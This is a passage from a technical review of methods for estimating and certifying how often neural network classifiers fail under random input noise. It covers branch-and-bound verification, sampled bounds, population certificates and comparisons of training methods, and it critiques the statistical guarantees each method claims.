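Even this margin is not a valid guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the scores can never cross, which here are 0 and 1. Levy and colleagues instead used limits five standard deviations above and below the mean, calculated from the scores. With the true limits and 100 images, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of the average overstating robustness by at least 5 percentage points is no more than 61%. The margin also accounts only for the choice of images, not for any error in RoMA's extrapolation for each image.

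### Distributions of safe distances across images

A formal verifier can find the safe distance of a single image without extrapolation, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) asked whether these distances follow a common pattern across images. For about 100 images per network, they searched in steps of 0.002 for the largest change per pixel that provably causes no failure.

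They studied 12 fully connected digit classifiers with ordinary training. For 11 of them, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the hypothesis that the distances are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. They conclude that an assessor may be able to judge a network from relatively few images.

This result is weak evidence because, with 100 images, the test does not detect gaps of up to about 9 percentage points. The pattern also did not hold for other networks. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the 12 architectures on deliberately disturbed inputs, using two training methods, and the test-image distances for all four resulting networks failed the log-normal test. The distances for five of six convolutional digit classifiers also failed, but these were less exact because the verifier often ran out of time or memory.

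Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, use the log-normal distribution to estimate a low quantile. Their robustness margin is the size of disturbance that all but a chosen share of correctly classified images can withstand, with 5% as the usual share. They compare two confidence intervals for it:

- **Log-normal.** If the logarithms of the distances have mean m and standard deviation v, the fitted margin is exp(m − 1.645v). The interval around it allows for sampling error in m and v.
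- **Distribution-free.** This interval uses only the ranking of the distances. With 100 images, the 95% interval runs from the second-shortest distance to the eleventh-shortest.

In tests on three digit classifiers, the log-normal method needed about 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks, and the distribution-free method needed at least 200. The log-normal intervals also agreed with the distribution-free result from 850 images, even for the one classifier out of 12 whose distances failed the log-normal test.

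The agreement is reassuring, but it is at a quantile with about five in every 100 images below it. For the 0.1% quantile, the log-normal formula still gives a lower limit from 100 images, while the distribution-free method needs about 3,700 for the same confidence. A sample of 100 images usually has none below that quantile, so using fewer images relies entirely on the assumed log-normal shape.

The distribution-free method can also overestimate robustness when the sample is too small. With 20 images, its lower limit is the shortest distance in the sample, which has a 36% chance of exceeding the true 5% margin. Kielhöfer and colleagues found the method unreliable below 20 images, but the lower limit reaches its stated confidence only with 72 or more.

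### Robustness curves

A different kind of fit describes how errors grow with the noise. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to a whole dataset and find the level that the network's mean squared error stays below in 95% of draws. They divide this level by the error without noise and plot the ratio against the standard deviation σ of the noise, relative to the spread of each input. The result is a robustness curve. They tested values of σ from 0 to 1 and fitted the Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

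f(σ) = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here a and d are the upper and lower plateaus, b sets the steepness, and c is the noise level at which the error grows fastest.

The fits explain more than 99% of the variance on all five datasets, but they can still be wrong at the ends. For handwritten digits with noise on every pixel, the fitted curve starts at 0.63 for zero noise, although the ratio there is 1 by definition. This error doesn't show in the overall fit because the curve later rises above 20. At the other end, the curve for a small dataset on cancer deaths levels off at 242 times the noise-free error, but it has reached only 94 times at σ = 1, where the measurements stop, so they don't cover the plateau.

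Levene and Harris also rank the datasets by an index that does not depend on the height of the curves. The cancer dataset ranks as the most robust, even though its error grows about 94-fold by σ = 1. A heart disease dataset ranks fourth of five, although its error less than doubles. The curves are more informative than this ranking, but they describe average error, which rare failures hardly affect.

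## Computing guaranteed intervals by dividing the input region

Branch and bound computes a guaranteed interval for p without assuming anything about the tail. It divides the input region into boxes and proves, for each box, whether the network fails there. Adding up the probabilities of these boxes gives the interval, and dividing the boxes further narrows it. The method works for networks with a few inputs but rarely for images.

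### Safe, failing and undecided boxes

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use the following procedure:

1. Start with one box that contains every possible input. Set the lower limit on p to 0 and the upper limit to 1.
2. Take the most probable undecided box and use bound propagation to find a lower and an upper limit on the score inside it.
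3. If the upper limit on the score is below zero, the whole box is safe. Subtract its probability from the upper limit on p.
4. If the lower limit on the score is at least zero, the network fails everywhere in the box. Add its probability to the lower limit on p.
5. Otherwise cut the box in two, and return to step 2 with both halves on the list.

The width of the interval equals the total probability of the undecided boxes, so the assessor can stop at any time. Boetius and colleagues prove that the interval always contains p. They also prove that it shrinks towards p if exact ties (s = 0) have probability zero and the cuts follow suitable rules.

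Steps 3 and 4 require the exact probability of a box. If the inputs are independent, this probability is the product of one-dimensional probabilities. For correlated Gaussian noise, the assessor can write the noise as a linear function of independent Gaussian variables and treat that function as an extra first layer of the network.

The published method does not correct for rounding. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so an upper limit calculated as 1 minus the probability of the safe boxes is unreliable once p is near 10⁻¹⁶.

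### An example with two inputs

Take a network with two ReLUs and the score

s(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1.3,

and let both inputs be uniform between −1 and 1. The failing inputs form a triangle with two sides of length 0.7 in a square of area 4, so p = 0.245/4 = 0.061.

Bound propagation is easy here because each ReLU takes its lowest and highest values at the edges of the box. If x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1, the score lies between −0.8 and 0.2, so the box is undecided. The table shows the guaranteed interval after cutting every undecided box down to a given width.

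| Box width | Undecided boxes | Lower limit on p | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 0.016 | 0.094 |
| 1/8 | 11 | 0.039 | 0.082 |
| 1/16 | 23 | 0.054 | 0.076 |
| 1/32 | 45 | 0.056 | 0.067 |

Each further halving of the width roughly halves the gap and doubles the number of undecided boxes. Small cases like this one can also be used to test sampling methods, because the interval is certain to contain the right answer.

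The method can give a useful interval even when failures are rare. In the linear example with τ = 4.75, if only inputs within 0.1 standard deviations of the boundary remain undecided, the interval for p runs from 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

### The cost of more inputs

The number of inputs is a much bigger obstacle. If the boundary depends on all d inputs, halving the width of the boxes multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d−1). That is a factor of 16 for five inputs, 256 for nine, and more than 10²³⁵ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

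A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem entirely. Boetius and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Marzari, Corsi and others that computing the exact share of failing inputs under uniform noise is #P-complete. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting how many assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula. A fast algorithm for any #P-complete problem would solve all of them quickly, and few computer scientists expect one to exist. But Boetius and colleagues point out that #P-completeness does not determine which problems can be solved in practice.

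Their own results show that good engineering can greatly reduce running time when there are few inputs. On a robustness problem from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, their program took 21 seconds on average. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes.

### Regression trees that place the cuts

Cutting boxes in half ignores where the boundary lies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to choose better cuts. For the most probable undecided box, their method works as follows:

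1. Draw samples from the box, some from the input model and some uniformly, and run the network on them.
2. If both safe and failing samples appear, keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs.
3. Fit a regression tree, which repeatedly cuts the box so that the samples in each part have similar outputs.
4. Use CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method, to label each of the resulting boxes safe, failing or undecided.

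The samples affect only where the cuts go. An unlucky sample therefore leads to a wider interval but never to a wrong one.

Li and colleagues compared the method with ProbStar, a 2023 tool by Tran, Choi and others. ProbStar follows the whole set of inputs through the network and splits that set into pieces on which the network is linear, so it handles only ReLU networks. The comparison used nine ACAS Xu networks and a property that forbids the advisory "clear of conflict". The table shows four of the results, converted to failure probabilities.

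| Network | Regression trees | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 1.5% | 47 s | 0.3% to 6.6% | 316 s |
| 2-2 | 0.8% to 7.6% | 241 s | 2.0% to 10.7% | 430 s |
| 3-1 | 2.8% to 7.7% | 190 s | 3.1% to 8.6% | 274 s |
| 5-3 | 0 to 2.7% | 81 s | 0 to 4.6% | 145 s |

The regression trees gave the narrower interval for all nine networks. But ProbStar's lower limit on p was higher for eight of them, so it was better at proving that failures exist. Both intervals are guaranteed to contain p, so an assessor can use their overlap, which is 0.3% to 1.5% for network 1-6. The running times are only roughly comparable, because the regression-tree method ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar ran on an ordinary processor.

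A basic branch-and-bound program that always halves the longest side did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. This is limited evidence against the method of Boetius and colleagues, because their program also has smarter rules for choosing cuts. In a second test, on versions of the networks with smooth tanh units instead of ReLUs, the basic program finished for two networks. On those two, it took around 20 times as long as the regression trees and gave slightly wider intervals.

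The second benchmark was a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. For two networks and two safety properties, the regression trees gave intervals 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65 wide, compared with 0.36 to 0.83 for ProbStar. This is a large improvement, but an interval 0.65 wide gives almost no information about safety.

Even the ACAS Xu intervals are wide compared with those from sampling. If p is about 5%, 10,000 plain samples estimate it to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence. The guaranteed bounds from branch and bound are worth the computation mainly when an assessor cannot accept any chance of a wrong bound, or when failures are too rare for sampling.

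The intervals are wide partly because the programs stopped refining early. On ACAS Xu, the regression-tree method stopped refining undecided boxes once their probability fell below 10⁻⁵. Each of these boxes adds very little to an interval's width, but the widest of the nine intervals, at 0.076, must include more than 7,000 of them.

### Probability outside the starting box

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so Li and colleagues start from a large finite box that holds, for example, 99.999% of the probability. The method never counts inputs outside this box as safe. The upper limit on p is 1 minus the total probability of the safe boxes, so in this example it cannot fall below 10⁻⁵, even if the network is safe everywhere inside the large box.

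In the linear example with p = 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, the best possible upper limit would be about ten times too high, which errs on the safe side. The limit would be optimistic only if an assessor added up the failing and undecided boxes but left out the probability outside the starting box. The theorem that the interval eventually becomes narrower than any chosen threshold also fails for thresholds below 10⁻⁵, unless the starting box is enlarged.

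Enlarging the box is simple. With five independent inputs, a box holding 99.999% of the probability extends 4.75 standard deviations in each direction. Extending it to 6.4 leaves a probability of less than 10⁻⁹ outside. Boetius and colleagues avoid leaving any probability outside by allowing unbounded boxes, which they split at 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on. The outermost boxes count as undecided, but their probability soon becomes negligible.

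### Splitting hidden units

For images, splitting the network's hidden units can be much more efficient than splitting its inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) picks a ReLU that may be either on or off and treats the two cases separately. In each case that ReLU is exactly linear, so the linear bounds on the score become tighter. The method then bounds the probability that both the case occurs and the network gives a safe output, and sums these bounds over all cases.

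Each program had two minutes to decide whether the network is robust to small Gaussian noise with a probability of at least 95%. The table shows the share of problems each program decided. PROVEN uses linear bounds without splitting. The last column gives the better result from two rules for choosing which hidden unit to split.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Splitting inputs | Splitting hidden units |
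|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU networks (linearizenn) | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classification (safenlp) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 77% | 47% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Dividing the input region works best for networks with four or five inputs. On the handwritten digits, it did not decide a larger share of cases than PROVEN, which suggests that it succeeded only where a single calculation over the whole region was already enough.

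Splitting hidden units scales to networks with 3,072 inputs but no longer gives a guaranteed interval. Each case corresponds to a region with many slanted faces instead of a box, and the exact probability of such a region is hard to compute in many dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate it by random sampling and report a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. They also cut off the Gaussian noise outside a ball that holds 99.7% of it, so the true p can be up to 0.3 percentage points higher than the p for the truncated noise. This error matters little for checking whether p is below 5%, but it is too large to support claims about probabilities near one in a million.

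### Bounding the whole output distribution

The methods so far give an interval for one threshold on the score. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of exceeding each threshold, for all thresholds at once. An assessor can then bound both how often the network fails and how often it comes within a given margin of failing.

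Their two enclosing ReLU networks, mentioned earlier, satisfy g₋(x) ≤ s(x) ≤ g₊(x) for every input, so for any threshold t

P(g₋(X) ≥ t) ≤ P(s(X) ≥ t) ≤ P(g₊(X) ≥ t).

At t = 0 the middle term is p. A ReLU network can form any curve made of straight pieces, so it can approximate a smooth unit such as tanh as closely as needed. One straight line from 0 to 1 lies up to 0.082 below the tanh curve, while two lines, each covering half the interval, reduce the largest error to 0.023. As the resolution increases, the bounds converge to the true distribution.

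The method handles convolutional networks and common smooth units, which competing approaches could not. The hardness result still applies, because computing the exact output distribution would also give the exact value of p.

### PT-LiRPA's sampled ranges

Bound propagation is loose largely because it overestimates the range of values entering each ReLU. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces the certified ranges with sampled ones. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the box, typically 350,000, and records the smallest and largest value entering each hidden unit. It then uses these narrower ranges to calculate linear bounds on the output in the usual way.

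In one example, a network with two inputs and four hidden units has a true output range of −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives certified bounds of −42 and 24.3. Using ranges estimated from 10,000 samples gives bounds of −34.4 and 24.2, so the lower bound is much closer to the true minimum.

PT-LiRPA is meant to show, with at least 99% confidence, that a region contains no failures. On a benchmark of 24 image problems, it proved 21 regions safe in this sense, while the leading certified verifier proved 15 and left six undecided. The value of this result depends on whether the 99% confidence level is correct.

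### Wilks's tolerance limits

The first version of the guarantee uses tolerance limits, which the statistician Samuel Wilks developed in the 1940s. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of the probability lies at or below the largest of n independent samples, by the same argument as for the highest score in scenario optimisation. For R = 0.999 and 99% confidence, this requires 4,603 samples.

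A range from the smallest to the largest sample can miss probability at both ends. The n samples divide the total probability into n + 1 pieces, and by symmetry the two outermost pieces together have the same distribution as the top two. These exceed 1 − R only if at most one sample falls in the top share 1 − R, so

P(range covers less than R) = Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹.

Marzari and colleagues use the one-sided formula for the two-sided range. With 4,603 samples, the actual confidence is therefore 94.4%, and reaching 99% requires about 6,640 samples.

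This mistake is easy to correct, but tolerance limits still cover only a stated share of the probability and can miss the extremes. In the linear example, the largest of 4,603 samples of u·X is typically around 3.6, while failures start at 4.75. A range can therefore cover 99.9% of the inputs and still exclude every failure.

### Whether the 99% survives many units

To combine m hidden units, Marzari and colleagues let each unit's range miss a share (1 − R)/m of the inputs, so that at most a share 1 − R falls outside one or more ranges. For 1,000 units, R = 0.999 and 99% confidence, their formula requires 11.5 million fresh samples per unit, or 11.5 billion in total. If the resulting linear bound is positive everywhere, p is at most 0.001 under uniform noise. Plain sampling can show the same with 4,603 samples if none of them fails.

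The published algorithm uses one batch of samples for all units. This is valid because error probabilities can be added without assuming independence. But the batch is too small, since for 1,000 units, 350,000 samples guarantee with 99% confidence only that about 96% of inputs stay within every range.

The second version of the guarantee aims to cover all inputs. It widens each end of a range by a correction from extreme value theory, on which CLEVER also relies. For the lower end the correction is

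(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − α)^(−a) − 1),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest samples, a describes the shape of the tail, and α is the allowed error for that end. The assessor has to estimate a from the same samples, and the theory behind the formula is exact only as the number of samples grows without limit.

In their two-input example, the values entering one unit can reach 7, but the corrected range stops at 6.99. This tiny shortfall shows that a corrected range can still be too narrow.

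Each unit's range has two ends, so the confidence that all m ranges are correct is at least 1 − 2mα. For α = 0.01, this lower bound is 98% for one unit, 80% for ten and zero for 50. The bound is conservative, and the actual confidence would be higher if errors tended to occur together. But if each range independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 ranges were all correct would be about two in a billion.

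Restoring 99% confidence for 1,000 units requires α = 0.000005. The correction is roughly proportional to 1/α, so it becomes about 2,000 times larger than at α = 0.01. Across six digit classifiers, the correction at α = 0.01 with 350,000 samples averaged 8% of the smallest observed value. At the smaller α, it would be more than 100 times the smallest observed value, making the ranges useless.

An experiment by Marzari and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On one of these classifiers, PT-LiRPA's bounds became looser than certified ones when the confidence for each end of an interval exceeded 99.5%. At 99.5%, the formula gives 99% overall confidence for only one unit.

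They state that their main comparisons satisfy 1 − 2mα ≥ 0.99 for the whole network, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. When the verifier also splits the region into smaller boxes, it samples new ranges for each box. Each new set of ranges can contain errors, but the stated confidence does not account for the number of boxes.

The claimed 99% confidence therefore no longer holds once the bounds are composed, although the bounds may often be right in practice. For the classifier in that experiment, the output bounds at α = 0.01 enclosed the exact ones for all ten classes. An assessor can use PT-LiRPA to find regions that are probably safe, but should calculate the confidence directly from the samples. If none of the 350,000 uniform samples fails, p is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence, regardless of the number of hidden units.

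## Going from single inputs to a whole model

Most of the methods so far estimate p for a single input, but a network in use receives a different input each time. Write p(x₀) for the failure probability around a clean input x₀. The failure rate for a whole population of inputs is the average

P = E[p(X₀)],

where X₀ is a clean input drawn at random from the population.

### A few fragile inputs dominate the average

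Suppose that one input in 1,000 has p = 0.1 and all the others have p = 10⁻⁹. Then

P = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁴.

The fragile inputs contribute about 99.999% of P. Halving their number would halve P, while making the other inputs a thousand times more robust would hardly change it.

An assessor who measures p precisely on 100 inputs has a 90% chance of picking no fragile ones. If that happens, the reported average is 10⁻⁹, 100,000 times too low. With 1,000 inputs, the chance of picking no fragile ones is still 37%.

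It is therefore usually better to test many inputs roughly than a few precisely. If N inputs get C noisy copies each, the variance of the estimated P is

Var(p(X₀))/N + E[p(X₀)(1 − p(X₀))]/(NC).

Extra copies reduce only the second term. In the example, a million network runs give a typical error of 10% if each run uses a new input, but 33% if they use 100 copies of each of 10,000 inputs. With one copy per input, the exact binomial bound also applies directly to P.

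Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) also found in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that one noisy copy per input is often accurate enough, because large relative errors on robust inputs barely affect the average and errors on individual inputs tend to cancel. The number of available inputs still limits what the estimate can detect. CIFAR-10, for example, has 10,000 test images, too few to reliably reveal fragile inputs that make up one in a million.

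The inputs used for the estimate must also be ones the network was not trained on. In one experiment, a network trained with noise failed on 1.9% of noisy training images and 7.6% of noisy test images, so an estimate from the training images would have been only a quarter of the failure rate on the test images.

An average p of 10⁻⁴ can mean that every input has p = 10⁻⁴, or that one input in 1,000 has p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0. The difference matters for medical scans, because the fragile scans might all come from the same machine.

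### Random pairs of nearby inputs

The definition by Mangal and colleagues requires nearly all random pairs of inputs within a distance δ of each other to have similarly close outputs. Their algorithm for checking this works as follows:

1. Place two copies of the network side by side, so that one input to the combined network is a pair.
2. Work backwards from the outputs that are too far apart to a set of flat-sided regions that contains every violating pair.
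3. Draw pairs from each region by importance sampling, discard those farther apart than δ, and estimate the probability of a violation.
4. Add up the estimates and compare the total with the permitted limit.

For images, nearby pairs are so rare that the definition is hard to use. If the inputs were standard Gaussian with 784 coordinates, two of them would typically be 40 apart. The probability that they are within 28 of each other, the typical length of the noise in earlier examples, is below 10⁻³². An assessor has to divide the total in step 4 by this probability, because otherwise almost any network would pass. The published outline does not spell out this division.

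The definition also gives little weight to unusual inputs. When δ is small, both members of a pair must come from the same small region, so each input counts in proportion to the square of its density. Inputs from a region with a tenth of the usual density count a hundredth as much. The result will look better than P if unusual inputs are more fragile. Mangal and colleagues also assume that the input distribution is known, and suggest using a standard one if it is not.

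### The cumulative robustness function

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a population with a curve instead of one number. Their cumulative robustness function is

R(t) = P(p(X₀) ≤ t),

the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most t. In the example above, R(10⁻⁹) is 99.9% and R(0.1) is 100%. The curve contains more information than the average, because P equals the area between the curve and 100%.

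Running multilevel splitting on every input would take too long, so Li and colleagues run it on a few and extrapolate to the rest:

1. Generate N inputs with a program that imitates the real population.
2. Run the network on 200 noisy copies of each, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the score.
3. Estimate p for each input as if its scores were normally distributed.
4. Run splitting on N₀ of the inputs, and fit a straight line that relates the logarithms of the two estimates.
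5. Use the line to correct the estimates for the remaining inputs, and calculate R(t).

The method was tested on a classifier that sorts handwritten characters into 50 classes. With 800 inputs, 60 of them measured by splitting, it took just under two hours and gave R(10⁻⁵) = 95.0%, R(10⁻¹⁰) = 86.4% and R(10⁻¹⁵) = 73.5%. So about one character in 20 had a failure probability above 10⁻⁵. Splitting alone covered 70 inputs in a similar time. Its results were close but varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points for R(10⁻⁵), compared with 0.4.

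These small deviations show that the method is repeatable but not that it is correct. The splitting runs used 200 samples and 10 chain steps per level, and Tit and colleagues found that splitting with few chain steps can underestimate p by many orders of magnitude. If that happened here, the regression would pass the error on to every input, and R(t) would be too high at small t. Plain sampling offers a check only at t = 10⁻⁵, where it gave 96.7%.

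### Certifying a population with an ε-net

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) certify a network's resistance to deliberate changes across a population of inputs. For each sampled input, they use a verifier or an attack to estimate the distance r to the nearest input that gets a different label. They also record κ, the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class.

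A user might require that every prediction with κ of at least 0.9 withstands all changes up to r = 0.01. A counterexample is an input with κ of at least 0.9 whose prediction can be altered by a change within that limit. Counterexamples fill a corner-shaped region in the plane of r and κ. An ε-net is a sample that contains at least one point from every such region whose probability is at least ε. If the sample is an ε-net and contains no counterexample, the probability that a randomly drawn input is a counterexample is below ε.

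A random sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · [ln(1/δ) + v ln(2s) − ln(1 − exp(−sε/8))].

Here v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For these corner-shaped regions, v = 2. The number of pixels, the number of classes and the size of the network do not appear in the formula, because each input enters only as a point in the plane. (They do affect how long it takes to find r.)

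Since s appears on both sides, it has to be found numerically. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.005, s is 989,534. Checking a single requirement fixed in advance would take about 53,000 samples, none of which could be a counterexample. The larger sample covers all combinations of r and κ at once, so the user can choose the requirement after seeing the results.

A user normally wants to know what fraction of the confident predictions are fragile. If at least a share w of inputs reaches the chosen κ, fewer than ε/w of those inputs are counterexamples. The method checks w on the same sample, and this check uses the other half of the total allowed error of 1%.

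With ε = 10⁻⁴ and w = 0.01, the guarantee is that fewer than 1% of the confident predictions are fragile. Reducing this to one in a million would take about 15 billion inputs, each with its own attack or verification. The guarantee has other gaps:

- There is no separate statement about the most confident predictions, here roughly the top 1.3% of the sample.
- An attack may miss the nearest failure and report too long a distance, which makes the certificate optimistic. A verifier errs in the safe direction.
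- If the user looks up a safe distance for each new input from its own κ, the possible errors add up. The chance of a wrong distance is below ε times the number of steps in the curve that relates the two. With 60 steps, the most in these experiments, this is 0.6%.

The certificate also limits random failures. If the noise never exceeds r, it can change the label only for inputs that are counterexamples, so the average probability of a changed label is also below ε/w. But an assessor interested only in random noise can show the same 1% limit by testing one noisy copy of each of 459 confident inputs, if no label changes.

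Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and checked each certificate against 10,000 test images. The test results were consistent with the certificate in 211 runs. In the other 19, the share of fragile predictions was higher than certified, with the largest excess being 1.7% instead of 1%. For the largest network, with about 9.5 million parameters, the procedure took 39 minutes on the ordinarily trained version and about five hours on the adversarially trained one.

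This is good evidence that the certificates carry over to similar images, but it doesn't rule out errors in the distances, because the same attack or verifier measured both sets. Neither dataset has 989,534 images, so the sample consisted of validation images with added Gaussian noise, which were not independent. With 10,000 independent images, the formula gives ε = 0.0072, and for w = 0.01 the guarantee weakens from 1% to 72%.

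### When the population changes

All of these figures depend on the population the test inputs came from. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the test population and the population in use, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. The failure rate in use is then at most P + Λ. If the share of fragile inputs in the first example grows from one in 1,000 to one in 100, Λ is 0.009 and the failure rate rises tenfold, to 10⁻³.

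The ε-net certificate is more sensitive. Blohm and colleagues prove that the limit on fragile predictions becomes

(ε + Λ) / (w − Λ).

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and w = 0.01, a shift of Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%. At Λ = 0.005 the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out.

In practice, Λ is hard to establish for images. In Blohm and colleagues' experiments it is strictly 1, because Gaussian noise produces pixel values that never occur in the original files. However, only a shift in r and κ affects the certificate, and that shift may be far smaller. Their results suggest that it usually was, although five of the six failed runs for one small digit network came from a single set of validation images, which may have differed from the test set.

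A more practical approach is to estimate P separately for known groups of inputs, such as daytime and nighttime pictures. If the mix of groups changes, the assessor can recalculate the overall rate from the new shares. This does not help with kinds of input that were missing from the test.

### Comparing training methods with PRBench

In the benchmark *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on seven datasets. They found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered by attacks, usually improves probabilistic robustness at least as much as methods designed for that purpose, but gives lower accuracy on clean images.

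The table shows their results for one architecture on CIFAR-10, converted to failure rates. PGD and ALP are standard forms of adversarial training, and KL-PGD is a variant introduced with the benchmark. AT-PR searches for attacks surrounded by the largest region of failures. The noise is uniform, with a half-width of 0.03 (about 8 grey levels) or 0.12. The benchmark averages only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise, but the last two columns also count the misclassified images as failures.

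| Training | Clean errors | Failures, noise 0.03 | Failures, noise 0.12 | With clean errors, 0.03 | With clean errors, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 7.4% | 55.4% |
| Uniform noise | 5.8% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.7% | 0.6% | 14.7% | 7.2% | 20.4% |
| AT-PR | 13.7% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| PGD | 16.2% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
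| KL-PGD | 12.5% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 12.8% | 17.1% |
| ALP | 26.0% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 26.6% | 31.0% |

The best method depends on what counts as a failure. If clean errors count, training with uniform noise gives the lowest failure rate at 0.03, and adversarial training does better only for much stronger noise.

This largely explains why Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They count clean errors, and on CIFAR-10 their noise-trained networks beat PGD-trained ones by about 4 percentage points at both noise levels. They also trained a separate network for the stronger noise, whereas the networks in the table were trained at 0.03 even when tested at 0.12.

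Averaging only over correctly classified images also means that each network is evaluated on a different set, with about 7,400 images for the ALP network and about 9,500 for the ordinary one. If the excluded images are harder, less accurate networks are evaluated on easier images. The benchmark must use a different average to calculate the gap between training and test images, because adding PGD's 11.4-point gap to its test result of 99.63% gives more than 100%. That average probably includes the misclassified images.

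The benchmark distinguishes poorly between good networks. At noise of 0.03, the robustness of the six adversarially trained networks and AT-PR ranges from 99.27% to 99.68%. The choice of test images alone can cause a standard error of up to 0.07 points for most of them, so the order of the top few means little. A second measure, the share of images with p of at most 1%, ranges from 97.85% to 98.24%, with a standard error of about 0.15 points. This measure also treats an image with p = 0.9% the same as one with p = 10⁻⁹. Neither measure can identify a network suitable for a limit of one in a million.

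### Training against most disturbances

In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed a compromise between training with random noise and adversarial training. According to *PRBench*, their method draws several noisy copies of each image and minimises the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ρ of disturbances. Setting ρ = 1 gives ordinary noise training, while with a very small ρ, training concentrates on the worst cases.

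In the benchmark, this network failed on 1.3% of disturbances at noise of 0.03 and 31.7% at 0.12, slightly worse than a network trained with uniform noise. It also misclassified more clean images (10.1%) and took 20 times as long to train. Zhang and colleagues report that the original code included misclassified clean images when calculating the share of robust images, so the older figures may not be comparable.

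*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from an upper limit on p. Let f(x) be the training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class. The limit that Zhang and colleagues prove there simplifies to

p ≤ E[f(X)] / f*,

where f* is the smallest loss on any failing input. In a failure, the right class gets a probability of at most ½, so f* is at least ln 2 = 0.69. The limit is too loose to certify rare failures. With f* = 0.69, showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ would require an average loss below 7 × 10⁻⁷.

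Lowering this limit directly would mean minimising the average loss under noise, which is ordinary noise training. The practical method instead uses a randomised attack to generate disturbed images and weights each by exp(−0.001 f), so that extreme cases count less.

It had the best probabilistic robustness in every comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although some gains were only 0.1 points. The largest gain was from 56.2% to 59.8%, under strong noise. Its resistance to attack was lower than that of PGD training, at 33% compared with 46% on one CIFAR-10 network.

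In one test, adding the weights to training with a simple one-step attack raised accuracy under PGD attack from 0% to 43%, but in three similar tests accuracy stayed at or near zero. The weights are unlikely to explain much of the increase. Even an image with a loss of 10 gets a weight of 0.99, so all images count almost equally. Chance differences between training runs seem a likelier cause.

### Differences between training seeds

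Models that differ only in their random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights, can differ widely in how often their robustness can be proven. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* compares ten such digit classifiers. All reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For each model, the paper measures how many of 100 test images a verifier could prove robust, meaning that no change of up to 0.007 per pixel alters the label. The average was 54%, but the standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 points, and the best and worst models were 83 points apart.

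Differences of 10–20% in the safe distance are enough to produce this spread, because the average certified share drops from 82% at a change of 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. The spread therefore does not mean that some networks are many times more robust than others. Part of it may also come from the verifier, which was limited to five minutes per image, as some networks may be harder to analyse.

The study did not measure failures under random noise, but p can be very sensitive to such differences. In the linear example, moving the boundary 10% closer raises p from 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.6 × 10⁻⁶, and moving it 10% farther lowers p to 8.7 × 10⁻⁸. Two copies of a network with the same accuracy could therefore differ about a hundredfold in failure probability.

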